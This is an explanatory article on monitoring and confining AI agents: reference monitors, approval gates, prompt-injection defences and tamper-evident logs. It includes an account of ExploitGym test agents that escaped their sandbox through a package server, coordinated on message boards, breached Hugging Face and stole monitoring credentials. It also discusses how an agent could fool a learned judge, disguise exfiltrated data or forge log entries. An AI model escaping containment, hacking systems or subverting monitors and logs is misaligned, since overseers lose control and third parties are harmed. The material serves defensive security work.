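The judge consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody can review them the way people review 7,500 lines of C. More fundamentally, a refinement proof needs a specification, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful email. Engineers could prove that the software multiplies the model's matrices correctly, but that wouldn't show that its verdicts are right. Researchers have proved narrow facts about small networks, for example that no slight change to the pixels of a particular image will alter the network's answer. "Never approves a deceptive email" is a much broader claim, and it has no formal definition to prove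 it against.

The usual way to keep the verified part small is to separate deciding from enforcing. A small verified program holds each action until an unverified judge decides whether to allow it. Many monitors for agents' tool calls work this way, and Guillotine, a proposed hypervisor for AI on separate hardware, relies on an unverified detector. The arrangement is older than language models. Walker described a "Guard" built on KSOS that connected a secret database to a less secret one. Operators or programs removed sensitive details from each reply, and the kernel then presented it to a security officer, an unverified judge who had to rule on it before it could pass.

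With a suitable design, engineers could prove that no email leaves unless the judge has approved that exact text, that the agent can't forge an approval or alter the judge's stored numbers, and that an email is held if the judge crashes. Running both programs on one machine is difficult in practice because large models usually run on graphics processors, which write to memory directly, and seL4's proofs hold only if such devices are absent or behave properly. The company could restrict the processor's memory access with further hardware, or run the judge on another machine and have it sign its verdicts.

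Now suppose the judge errs. Let F be the set of actions that the fixed rules permit, and let the enforcer carry out action a only if

a ∈ F and judge(a) = allow.

If the judge approves everything, the agent can take any action in F but none outside it. It still can't access the payroll, because the payroll rule doesn't depend on the judge. In Lampson's terms, the judge is outside the TCB for the payroll rule but inside the TCB for the rule against harmful emails. This limit holds only if the judge can refuse actions but can't permit actions outside F. If the company lets the judge grant exceptions, such as access to an unlisted server, one wrong verdict can let the agent act outside F.

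Within F, the judge's accuracy limits the protection. If the judge misses 1% of harmful emails, and its misses are independent, an agent that tries 100 times gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the enforcer suspends the agent after the first refusal, that probability falls to 1%, because the first attempt has to succeed. But if the judge also wrongly refuses 1% of harmless emails, an honest agent that writes 1,000 a day will trigger about ten suspensions a day, and someone has to review each one.

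The judge's 1% error rate may mean little because testers measured it on a sample they chose, whereas the seL4 proof covers every possible input to the kernel. The agent writes the text that the judge reads, so it can influence the verdict without touching the judge's memory. An agent with a copy of the judge, or of a similar model, could revise a draft privately until the copy approved it and submit only that version.

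The company can make F smaller, for example by having the enforcer block attachments, block emails to anyone except customers who have written first, and cap the agent at twenty emails an hour. These limits would hold even if the judge failed completely, but they would not stop the agent from telling a persuasive lie to a customer who had asked it a question.

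## Checking an AI agent's actions before they take effect

A language model produces only text. The bug-fixing agent can change files and send data because a program around the model, usually called a framework or harness, reads the model's output and runs the commands in it. Engineers call the point between the output and its execution the tool boundary. The tool boundary is a good place for a small enforcer, because every action the model takes through its tools has to become a specific request there.

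### From proposal to effect

Suppose the agent has finished a fix and proposes a command that sends the changed file to the company's release server. The monitor intercepts the command before it runs.

The monitor first normalises the request, turning it into one complete, unambiguous description. A file can have several names, and a command can contain variables that the shell fills in only when it runs. If the monitor checked only the text as written, it might approve one file while the shell sent another. So it works out which file the command refers to, the hash of that file's contents, the address of the server and the identity of the caller.

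*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies how to check high-risk actions, such as bank transfers, before they take effect. The monitor checks only a final action with every parameter filled in, not a plan or a summary. Approval can then lead to a single-use grant for that exact action, which doesn't work if the amount or recipient changes. In each of 100 trials of the paper's sample implementation, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded.

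The monitor then compares the action with the policy. An access matrix looks at one request at a time, but many rules depend on what happened earlier. The company may not mind the agent contacting an outside server unless it has already read customer records. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe the usual way of handling this. The monitor keeps a state s, which records the facts that matter for security, such as which sensitive files the agent has read. For a proposed tool call t, it computes the state that would follow,

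s′ = Δ(s, t),

and asks whether the policy allows s′. If it does, the monitor runs the call and s′ becomes the current state. Otherwise it discards s′ and nothing happens. Some monitors can also hold an action until a person or a second model has decided.

Finally, the monitor sends the agent the result. If the message explains that the release server accepts only reviewed code, an honest agent can ask for a review instead of retrying the command. A hostile agent can also learn from the explanation, but this does little harm when the policy consists of fixed rules, which the company should assume the agent knows anyway. Explanations are riskier when a learned judge made the decision, because each one helps the agent adjust its next attempt.

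### Why a rule in the prompt is not a reference monitor

It would be less work for the company to write "never open the payroll file" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each task. However, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Ring-0 by Default* that such rules meet none of Anderson's three requirements.

The system prompt, the user's request and the contents of every file and web page reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably tell which text it should obey. A sentence in a downloaded document can therefore override a rule given only in the system prompt. Harnesses also shorten long conversations to save space, which can remove the rule. Nothing compares the model's output with the rule, so a command that breaks it still runs. Nobody can analyse the model well enough to establish that it will always comply.

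Li and colleagues came to this through a wider comparison of coding agents and operating systems. They took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for each one's counterpart in today's agents. Only 11 had carried over with their protection intact, while 65 had no counterpart, and most of those were protections. The documentation often left it unclear whether code or prompt text enforced a boundary, so they ran 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 mechanisms. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms, refined it for 7 and changed the verdict for 2.

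They found that access checks tend to sit inside individual tools rather than around the whole process, so one tool may block an action that another will carry out. Such a boundary holds only if the model doesn't try another tool after the first one blocks it. The experiments tested whether boundaries inside the agent held, not how often attacks succeed. A company that runs the whole agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to everything else, has an outer boundary that doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

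### Holding an action until its consequences are visible

Kairos (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine and puts the monitor at the machine's outer boundary. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent wrote all leave the machine as the same few kinds of file and network operation, so the monitor doesn't need a list of the agent's tools.

Kairos mainly addresses prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read. The first step of such an attack often looks like ordinary work. In one example, an agent setting up a project follows an online guide whose steps include installing a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so a monitor that blocks this one will also block legitimate setups, but allowing it may let an attack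 through.

Kairos can defer the decision instead. The hook appears installed to the agent, but the file exists only in a temporary copy. When the agent later saves a version of the code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The fixed policy blocks that request. A "decision oracle", by default a language model, then reviews the whole sequence and discards the hook before it reaches the real project.

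The monitor holds different kinds of actions in different ways. It can keep file changes in a temporary copy and later apply or discard them. If the agent sends a message and needs only a confirmation, the monitor can hold the message and return a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer, as when it fetches a web page, it has to wait for the decision. In theory, a monitor that can withhold an action and release it later can enforce strictly more policies than one that can only allow actions or stop the program.

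On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in an agent's tasks, Kairos cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, compared with 82.7% without any defence. A strict version that refused, rather than deferred, every action the policy couldn't approve stopped attacks about equally well, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks. The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request.

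The 2.7% applies to an agent that outsiders have misled and is weak evidence about an agent with harmful goals of its own. Hempel and colleagues separate two properties. Confinement means that nothing leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it, and under their assumptions it holds for any agent. Authorization means that the monitor releases only what it should. Kairos checks this by tracking where data came from, on the assumption that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise the data. An agent that encoded the payroll before sending it could defeat the tracking, and the company would then depend on confinement and on the oracle's judgement of whatever the policy deferred.

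### Making the agent prove that an action is safe

Whoever writes the policy will find it hard to foresee every situation in which a permitted action might do harm. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose stating only what must remain true and requiring the agent to prove that each action keeps it true. A program called the Airlock holds the protected resources and checks the proofs.

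In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract limits total commitments to €2,000 including fees, lets only the consulate receive the passport, and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7. For a task record x, the condition is

B(x): spent ≤ 2000, and recipients of the passport ⊆ {consulate}, and rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h.

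Before each tool call, the Airlock works out what the agent must prove to show that B will hold throughout the call, whatever the outside world returns. Suppose the agent has committed €900 and tries to book another hotel, rated 8, for up to €700. It must prove that 900 + 700 ≤ 2,000, that 8 ≥ 7 and that the booking sends the passport nowhere. If the hotel cost €1,200, the agent would have to prove that 2,100 ≤ 2,000, which has no valid proof, so the Airlock would refuse the call.

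The agent in the example has mixed loyalties. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. A language model that both parties chose in advance then rates the hotel 5. When the agent asks again, it gets the same recorded answer, so it can't repeat the question until the model makes a mistake. Later, a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to a fake visa office. The Airlock blocks this because the recipient isn't the consulate, and doesn't need to recognise the fraud to do so.

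The untrusted party has to find the proof, which can take a long search, while checking it is easy. The family also doesn't have to turn its budget into a limit on each payment. But someone still has to write the contract in formal language and describe accurately what each tool does. If a hotel can charge more than the booking tool's description allows, the family could exceed its budget even with a valid proof. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the constraints hold for every agent, including a malicious one, provided that the Airlock isolates the agent and the descriptions are right. They also formalised the argument in the Lean proof assistant. Their construction covers a single agent under a single contract.

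### Adding up uncertain evidence

Many policies depend on facts that a monitor can only estimate, such as whether a message contains confidential information. Monitors usually treat any estimate below a chosen threshold as harmless. Solko-Breslin and colleagues show how this can fail over several steps.

In their example, an agent wants to send an outside service a text based on two earlier messages. A classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of being confidential and the second 0.25. With a threshold of 0.50, both count as harmless and the monitor allows the call. But the policy forbids the call if either message is confidential. If the two probabilities were independent, the chance of that would be

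1 − (0.55 × 0.75) ≈ 0.59.

The monitor can't assume independence, because the same unfamiliar project name might have caused the classifier to err both times. Without that assumption, the probability that at least one message is confidential can be anywhere from 0.45, if the second message is confidential only when the first one is, to 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, if they are never both confidential. A cautious monitor uses 0.70 and blocks the call.

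Computing the exact worst-case risk quickly becomes impractical as the sequence of actions grows. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that can overstate the risk but never understate it. If R is the true worst-case risk, R′ the approximation and τ the highest risk the company accepts, then R′ ≥ R, so R′ ≤ τ guarantees R ≤ τ. Overestimating the risk makes the monitor refuse some harmless calls. On benchmarks for agents that use a terminal, they found that the monitor balanced preventing leaks and allowing work better than earlier methods did.

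The guarantee is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. An engineer can estimate a classifier's failure rate by testing it on labelled examples. If it makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, she can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker can't change this rate, and they leave others to test that assumption. The assumption is doubtful when a capable agent writes the text the classifier reads.

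### Approval buttons that do not stop the agent

Many companies rely on a person to approve risky actions, which works only if nothing happens while the person is deciding. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the approval, cancel and timeout controls in six open-source frameworks: the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small programs without a language model, so any failure would come from the framework.

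Five of the six frameworks could pause an action for approval, but in all five, another action from the same step could go ahead during the pause. Suppose the bug-fixing agent proposes to release a fix and to email the customer that it is live. The framework pauses the release for approval, and an engineer rejects it, but the email has already gone out. Khan also found frameworks that repeated an action after a pause, and others in which an action took effect after the operator had cancelled the run or it had timed out.

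Khan then connected real models to unmodified frameworks, and 215 of 1,200 runs (about 18%) leaked. A run leaked whenever the model proposed the risky combination of parallel actions, but how often that happened varied greatly by model and task. In a more realistic customer-service benchmark, the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear, though planted instructions could trigger it reliably. The vendors had mostly implied a complete stop rather than promised one, so he calls the problem a mismatch with what operators expect and leaves open whether each case is a bug.

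Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action has to pass through. It holds each action until someone approves or rejects it, cancels rejected actions, ignores duplicates and blocks anything from a cancelled run. SoundGate stopped every violation he had measured and added about a millisecond per write. Khan verified a model of its core, then compared the model with the running code over 12 million operations and found no differences. This is strong evidence that the code matches the model, but it is weaker than the proof that links seL4's specification to its C code.

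### How far each design establishes complete mediation

All of these results depend on the agent having no route around the monitor.

| Design | What its developers established | What they assume about other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos (Hempel and colleagues) | Every operation on the monitored file and network channels passes the monitor | The virtual machine has no other channels, the agent can't escape from it, and the model's provider doesn't help the attacker |
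| Proof-Carrying Contracts (Ciliberto and colleagues) | No call that the Airlock accepts can break the contract | The contract's tools are the agent's only connection to the outside |
| Probabilistic verification (Solko-Breslin and colleagues) | An upper bound on the risk of each call the monitor checks | The attacker can't bypass or disable the monitor |
| SoundGate (Khan) | The operating system's kernel can force network traffic through the gate | Tools don't act through shared files or memory outside the gate |
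| Single-use grants (Wu and colleagues) | In tests, a grant worked once and only for the approved action | The company that deploys the system closes all other routes |

None of the developers proves complete mediation for a whole deployed system. Kairos and SoundGate come closest, because they check the agent's operations at the point where those must leave its environment. But complete mediation still depends on the virtual machine, the kernel, the network settings and every outside service that the agent may contact. For example, the bug-fixing agent needs a package server, which needs internet access to fetch packages. If the agent can make that server perform other tasks, the monitor will detect only permitted requests to a permitted address.

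### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A package server of this kind failed in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing its own models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents worked in isolated containers without direct internet access. Some tasks required software packages, so OpenAI let the containers use JFrog's Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted itself and that fetched packages from public sites for them.

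The agents got through Artifactory to the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also been leaving one another messages in Artifactory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

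OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. But Artifactory, a general-purpose product for distributing packages, became part of the trusted computing base (TCB) once it provided a way out of the sandbox. By Anderson's standard, someone should have shown that it could withstand attacks by the agents.

People had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What they did |
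|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July alert |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported network scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an Artifactory outage, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control | They rebuilt Artifactory and told JFrog about the flaw; the tests resumed on 7 July |
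| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI system had broken in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reported unusual activity involving Artifactory's access rights | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It informed Hugging Face and announced its role on 21 July |

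This record of alerts and decisions comes from OpenAI itself. METR's investigators, who worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour and did not examine the company's response.

### Why the response lagged

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a monitoring system that uses language models to separate real signs of attack from routine noise. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself.

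Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know for a week that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The alert of 19 July concerned separate activity, in which the agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems. The company discovered the breach while investigating that activity.

The alert of 27 June was the clearest missed opportunity. The tool worked, and the responders correctly identified both the test and the message board, but they let the run continue. This may be partly because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so signs of hacking looked like expected behavior. The evaluation went on for another 22 days, apart from a short break in July.

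Information also did not reach the right people within the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage did not realize that agents were communicating, although one team had seen this in May and the on-call responders had in June. The July responders therefore treated the problem as a flaw in one server. They repaired the flaw, and the rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed.

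OpenAI also wasn't using chain-of-thought monitoring on these tests, though it had the method available. A second model reads the reasoning an agent writes as it works and looks for signs of misconduct. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after the breach, once it had improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour. An earlier page would also have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the run, which they did not do on 27 June.

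On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. That was too late to prevent the agents from using stolen credentials at 14:43 to read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that these secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. A monitor is out-of-band only while the system it monitors lacks its credentials, so this monitor was no longer out-of-band.

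### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment and moved untrusted code into virtual machines. Two separate layers now restrict network access, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster. OpenAI also added controls to keep a compromised workload from changing its own limits, and is adding decoys and tripwires as hidden checks to supplement the network restrictions.

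The changes to human oversight may matter more. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop or restart a run, and building tools to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

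On 27 June the responders needed a reason to stop the run, but the 30-minute rule now makes pausing the default. On 19 July the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But it applies only to alerts that OpenAI classes as most severe, and someone could still decide that network scanning during a hacking test doesn't qualify.

OpenAI also tested the safeguards it had left off. Its production harness and system prompt could reduce the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked. Instructions can clearly make such behaviour much rarer, even though a rule in a prompt guarantees nothing. But making it rare isn't enough at this scale, since METR reports that the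 July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If one agent in 10,000 still broke out, 30,000 runs would produce about three escapes, and a message board would let the other agents use what those three had found.

Other developers have had similar failures. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Outsiders still learn of such cases mainly when a company chooses to report them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki to use as a message board. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer. No US law required it to disclose them. The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident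 and two days to report the most serious ones. The European Commission confirmed it had received OpenAI's report about the wiki but would not say when.

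## Logs that the monitored system cannot rewrite

Hugging Face reconstructed the July 2026 break-in from more than 17,000 recorded events. Those records would have been of little use if the agents had been able to rewrite them. When a monitor lets a harmful action through, investigators depend on the log to learn what happened, and the intruder has a strong reason to change it. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) observes that experienced attackers often target the logging system first.

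### A log shares its machine's fate

The simplest log is a file on the machine whose activity it records. A program that takes over the kernel can rewrite the file and find any key in memory that the machine uses to sign entries. The log is therefore least reliable after a successful attack, when the company needs it most.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI agents keep their logs in a simple text file that add-on tools can overwrite. Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source assistants that people run on their own machines: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Acting as someone who could send the agent messages, they managed to tamper with the logs of all but Nanobot. The attack worked even on IronClaw, whose developers had made security a main goal. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a container, which kept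 the test attacks from altering the agent's program files but did not protect the log. The tests mostly used recommended default settings, so a careful administrator might protect the log better. Pirch and colleagues advise letting only the harness write to the log.

### Moving the record out of reach

Append-only permissions are the simplest remedy. Linux can mark a file so that programs can add lines at the end but can't change or delete earlier ones. Only an administrator can remove the mark, so it protects the log as long as the agent lacks administrator rights. It doesn't protect the log from an agent that has taken over the kernel.

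A stronger remedy is to send each entry to a separate host as soon as the machine writes it. The agent's machine should only be able to add entries there. If the agent later takes over its own machine, it can stop or falsify new entries, but it can't change those already sent. It can still alter any entries waiting to be sent. If the machine forwards its log every ten seconds and the agent makes 50 requests a second, up to 500 entries may still be on the machine when the agent takes control. An agent that steals credentials from the separate host's administrators can also edit the copy there.

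Write-once storage protects the entries even from those administrators. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey pointed out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. Preventing deletion takes hardware, and they suggested recordable CDs, write-once disks or paper. They cited Clifford Stoll, who tracked an intruder through his laboratory's computers in the 1980s and attached a printer to a networked machine because nobody can edit a printed line over a network. Some products sold as write-once prevent rewriting only in software, however, which makes that software part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

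A one-way link, or data diode, removes the path back from the log host to the agent. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light transmitter on the agent's side and only a receiver on the log host's side, so nothing can travel back, whatever software the two machines run. The agent can't log in to the log host, read its records or find out whether an attack on it worked. It can still send a malformed entry that exploits a flaw in the receiving program, so that program should be small and should save entries to write-once storage.

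The log host can't send anything, so it can't request retransmission of a lost entry. The sender therefore numbers the entries and transmits each one several times. If the link loses one transmission in 1,000 and losses are independent, sending each entry three times reduces the loss to about one entry in a billion. A missing number reveals a lost entry, as long as the sender still numbers entries correctly.

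### Hash chains

Some machines have no permanent connection to a log host, and some companies don't trust whoever stores their logs. They can still make the log tamper-evident, so that someone can detect later changes. The basic method links every entry to the one before it with a cryptographic hash function H. If mᵢ is the i-th entry and ‖ means joining two strings, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ),

where h₀ is a fixed starting value. Changing m₂ changes h₂, which changes h₃ and every value after it. Anyone who has a trustworthy copy of h₅ can check all five entries by recomputing the chain.

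However, anyone can compute H without a key. An agent that controls the log file can alter m₂, recompute everything from h₂ onward and produce a chain that looks valid. The chain therefore protects entries only up to the latest value that someone has stored where the agent cannot change it.

### Erasing the key after each entry

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Tagging each entry stops an outsider from rebuilding the chain. But if the machine always used the same key, an intruder who took over the machine would find the key and could tag a false history.

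The solution is to replace the key after every entry and erase the old one. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, a paper whose first version dates from 1998, developed this idea, known as forward security. Ma and Tsudik credit them with first defining what it requires of a log. Schneier and Kelsey combined it with a hash chain. In simplified form, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a first key k₁, and for each entry the logging machine computes

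tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ) and kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ).

The logging machine stores the tag tᵢ with the entry and immediately erases the key kᵢ. The trusted machine can compute every key from k₁, so it can check every tag. An intruder who finds k₄ can compute k₅ and all later keys, but getting k₃ would require reversing the hash function, which is infeasible. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry under a key derived from kᵢ, so the intruder can't read the earlier entries either.

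All this depends on the machine erasing the old keys. If the company saves snapshots of the agent's virtual machine, a snapshot may contain an old key, and an agent that finds the key can forge entries from the time it was in use onward. An intruder that takes over the machine after it writes an entry but before it erases the key can forge that entry too.

### A five-entry log

Suppose an honest record of the bug-fixing agent's afternoon would read:

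1. The agent opens the source code.
2. The agent downloads a package.
3. The agent runs an unfamiliar program.
4. The agent reads the payroll file.
5. The agent sends data to an unlisted server.

The unfamiliar program exploits a flaw in the kernel. The agent gains control of the machine just after the machine has written entry 3 and erased k₃. The agent now has three genuine entries, their tags and k₄.

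| What the agent does | Hash chain kept on the machine | Chain with forward-secure tags | Chain, tags and a copy of h₃ elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes entry 2 | Not detected | Detected | Detected |
| Removes entry 3 and continues the log | Not detected | Detected | Detected |
| Removes entry 3 and ends the log at entry 2 | Not detected | Not detected from the log alone | Detected |
| Writes harmless entries in place of 4 and 5 | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
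| Writes nothing after entry 3 | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

To change entry 2, the agent would need new tags for entries 2 and 3, and it has neither key. But this protects the log only if someone checks those two tags. Schneier and Kelsey reasoned that a valid tag on one value in the chain authenticates every earlier entry, so a reviewer could send just the last tag to the trusted machine. Ma and Tsudik showed that this fails after a takeover. The agent can change entry 2, rebuild the chain and use k₅ to put a valid tag on entry 5. A reviewer who checks only the chain and the last tag will accept the altered log. The trusted machine can detect the change only by checking every tag.

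The two papers also disagree about whether the trusted machine can detect that the most recent entries were deleted. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that it would notice the next time the two machines communicated. Ma and Tsudik replied that it couldn't, unless it knew how many entries to expect. Both are partly right. Without k₃, the agent can't add anything valid after entry 2, not even the closing entry that an honest machine writes when it shuts a log. The company will eventually see that the log stopped without a closing entry. But a crash would look the same, and the company still won't know that the agent ran an unfamiliar program.

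Ma and Tsudik proposed combining all the tags into one running tag and erasing the individual ones. After entry 3, the machine holds a single tag that covers all three entries. To pass off a two-entry log as complete, the agent would need the running tag as it stood after entry 2, which the machine no longer has. An agent that saved a copy of the shorter log and its tag before the takeover could still put them back. The verifier also has to process the whole log to check a single entry.

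Nothing in the table detects false entries written after the takeover, because the agent has k₄ and can compute k₅, so the entries carry correct tags. If the agent falsely writes "ran the tests" and "finished the task", the trusted machine will accept both. Schneier and Kelsey state at the outset that an attacker who controls the machine can make it write anything.

### Hash trees with published roots

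Checking a hash chain means processing every entry between the one in question and a trusted value, which is slow for a log with millions of entries. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), used a tree instead. The log server hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, covers everything. Write aᵢ = H(mᵢ) and b = H(a₁ ‖ a₂). In a simplified version of such a tree, the roots after three and five entries are

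R₃ = H(b ‖ a₃)

R₅ = H(H(b ‖ H(a₃ ‖ a₄)) ‖ a₅).

Suppose the server published R₃ before the takeover and publishes R₅ afterwards. An auditor requests b, a₃, a₄ and a₅ from the server and recomputes both roots. If they match the published ones, the longer log begins with the same three entries as the shorter one. The auditor can check this without reading the entries. If the agent had changed entry 2, no set of values would produce both roots.

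The server can also prove that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 2, it supplies the entry along with a₁, H(a₃ ‖ a₄) and a₅, from which the auditor can compute R₅. Each doubling of the log adds about one more hash to the proof. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a proof of 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. The prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core.

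A dishonest server could keep two versions of the log and show each to a different auditor. Each version would pass every check on its own. To catch this, the auditors have to compare the roots they have received, or the server has to publish its roots where everyone sees the same ones. A root also does not cover entries written after it, so if the server publishes a root every 100 entries, an intruder can rewrite up to 99 recent entries without contradicting any published root.

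### Unaltered, complete, true and read

A company that calls its log tamper-evident claims only that someone could detect changes to the entries. Its customers may also assume that no entries are missing, that the entries are true and that somebody reads them.

Cryptographic chains and tags can reveal that someone removed a log entry, but not that the machine never wrote one. To find such an omission, the company needs a second record that the agent doesn't write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. An auditor compares the agent's log with the authorization server's list of approvals and the mail gateway's list of deliveries. The agent's log contains a chat-window confirmation for one email, and the gateway delivered it, but the server has no approval for that recipient and attachment.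 If the server's log is complete, this one email refutes the firm's statement. For another email, the server's log was lost during a storage migration, and Zhao treats that case as undecidable.

The gateway's list is complete only if every external email has to pass through the gateway. This requirement is complete mediation, applied to recording emails rather than permitting them.

The absence of a log entry is hard to interpret. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes that a monitor call an expected event "unobserved" only when the necessary sensors were working and had no known gaps. Otherwise the event's status is "unknown". Even "unobserved" doesn't prove that the event never happened. An hour without payroll entries is much stronger evidence that there was no payroll activity if the company can show that the logger was running for the whole hour.

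A signature from a key held in hardware shows which device signed a log entry, but not whether the entry is true. An entry is more reliable when the component that carries out the action writes it. If the kernel opens the payroll file, for example, the kernel's record is better evidence than the agent's summary of its own work. Even an accurate record of a click doesn't show what the person who clicked understood.

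Finally, someone has to read the log. Crosby and Wallach note that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines it. Reading the log is not enough by itself, since OpenAI's staff identified the agents' message board in June 2026 but let the test continue.

### What the agent designs record, and at what cost

Public bodies have begun to ask for protected agent logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) tells companies that deploy agents to configure tamper evidence and log protection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a US government cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, starting in December 2027 with the first group of uses. But Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records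 would settle a given claim about an agent.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code that combines most of the methods above. For each action, the prototype records what the model proposed, which rules applied, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It also records the documents the agent consulted, the software versions and any other agent that delegated the task, but not the model's reasoning. It chains the events, groups every hundred into a hash tree and puts the root on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Each root also incorporates the previous one, so a missing group of events leaves a visible gap.

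The recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain text logging, a negligible difference for an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply. It used 512 bytes per event instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to sign a blockchain transaction, which a finished product could send in the background. At the assumed fees, publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event a second, a new root would appear every 100 seconds. Shortening the interval to ten seconds would raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

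Bindschaedler and colleagues edited a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed every edit except the one to the final event, which has no later event to reveal a change. Adding the tree revealed all ten. A capable intruder would instead write a complete alternative history with its own valid hashes. Neither the chain nor the tree could detect this, but comparison with the published roots did in all ten trials. The recorder does not guarantee that every action reaches it, or that entries are true once an intruder controls the host.

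The blockchain seems unnecessary for a company monitoring its own agent, since a separate host could hold the roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues say hash chains and write-once storage are enough for internal audits. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a trusted record keeper.

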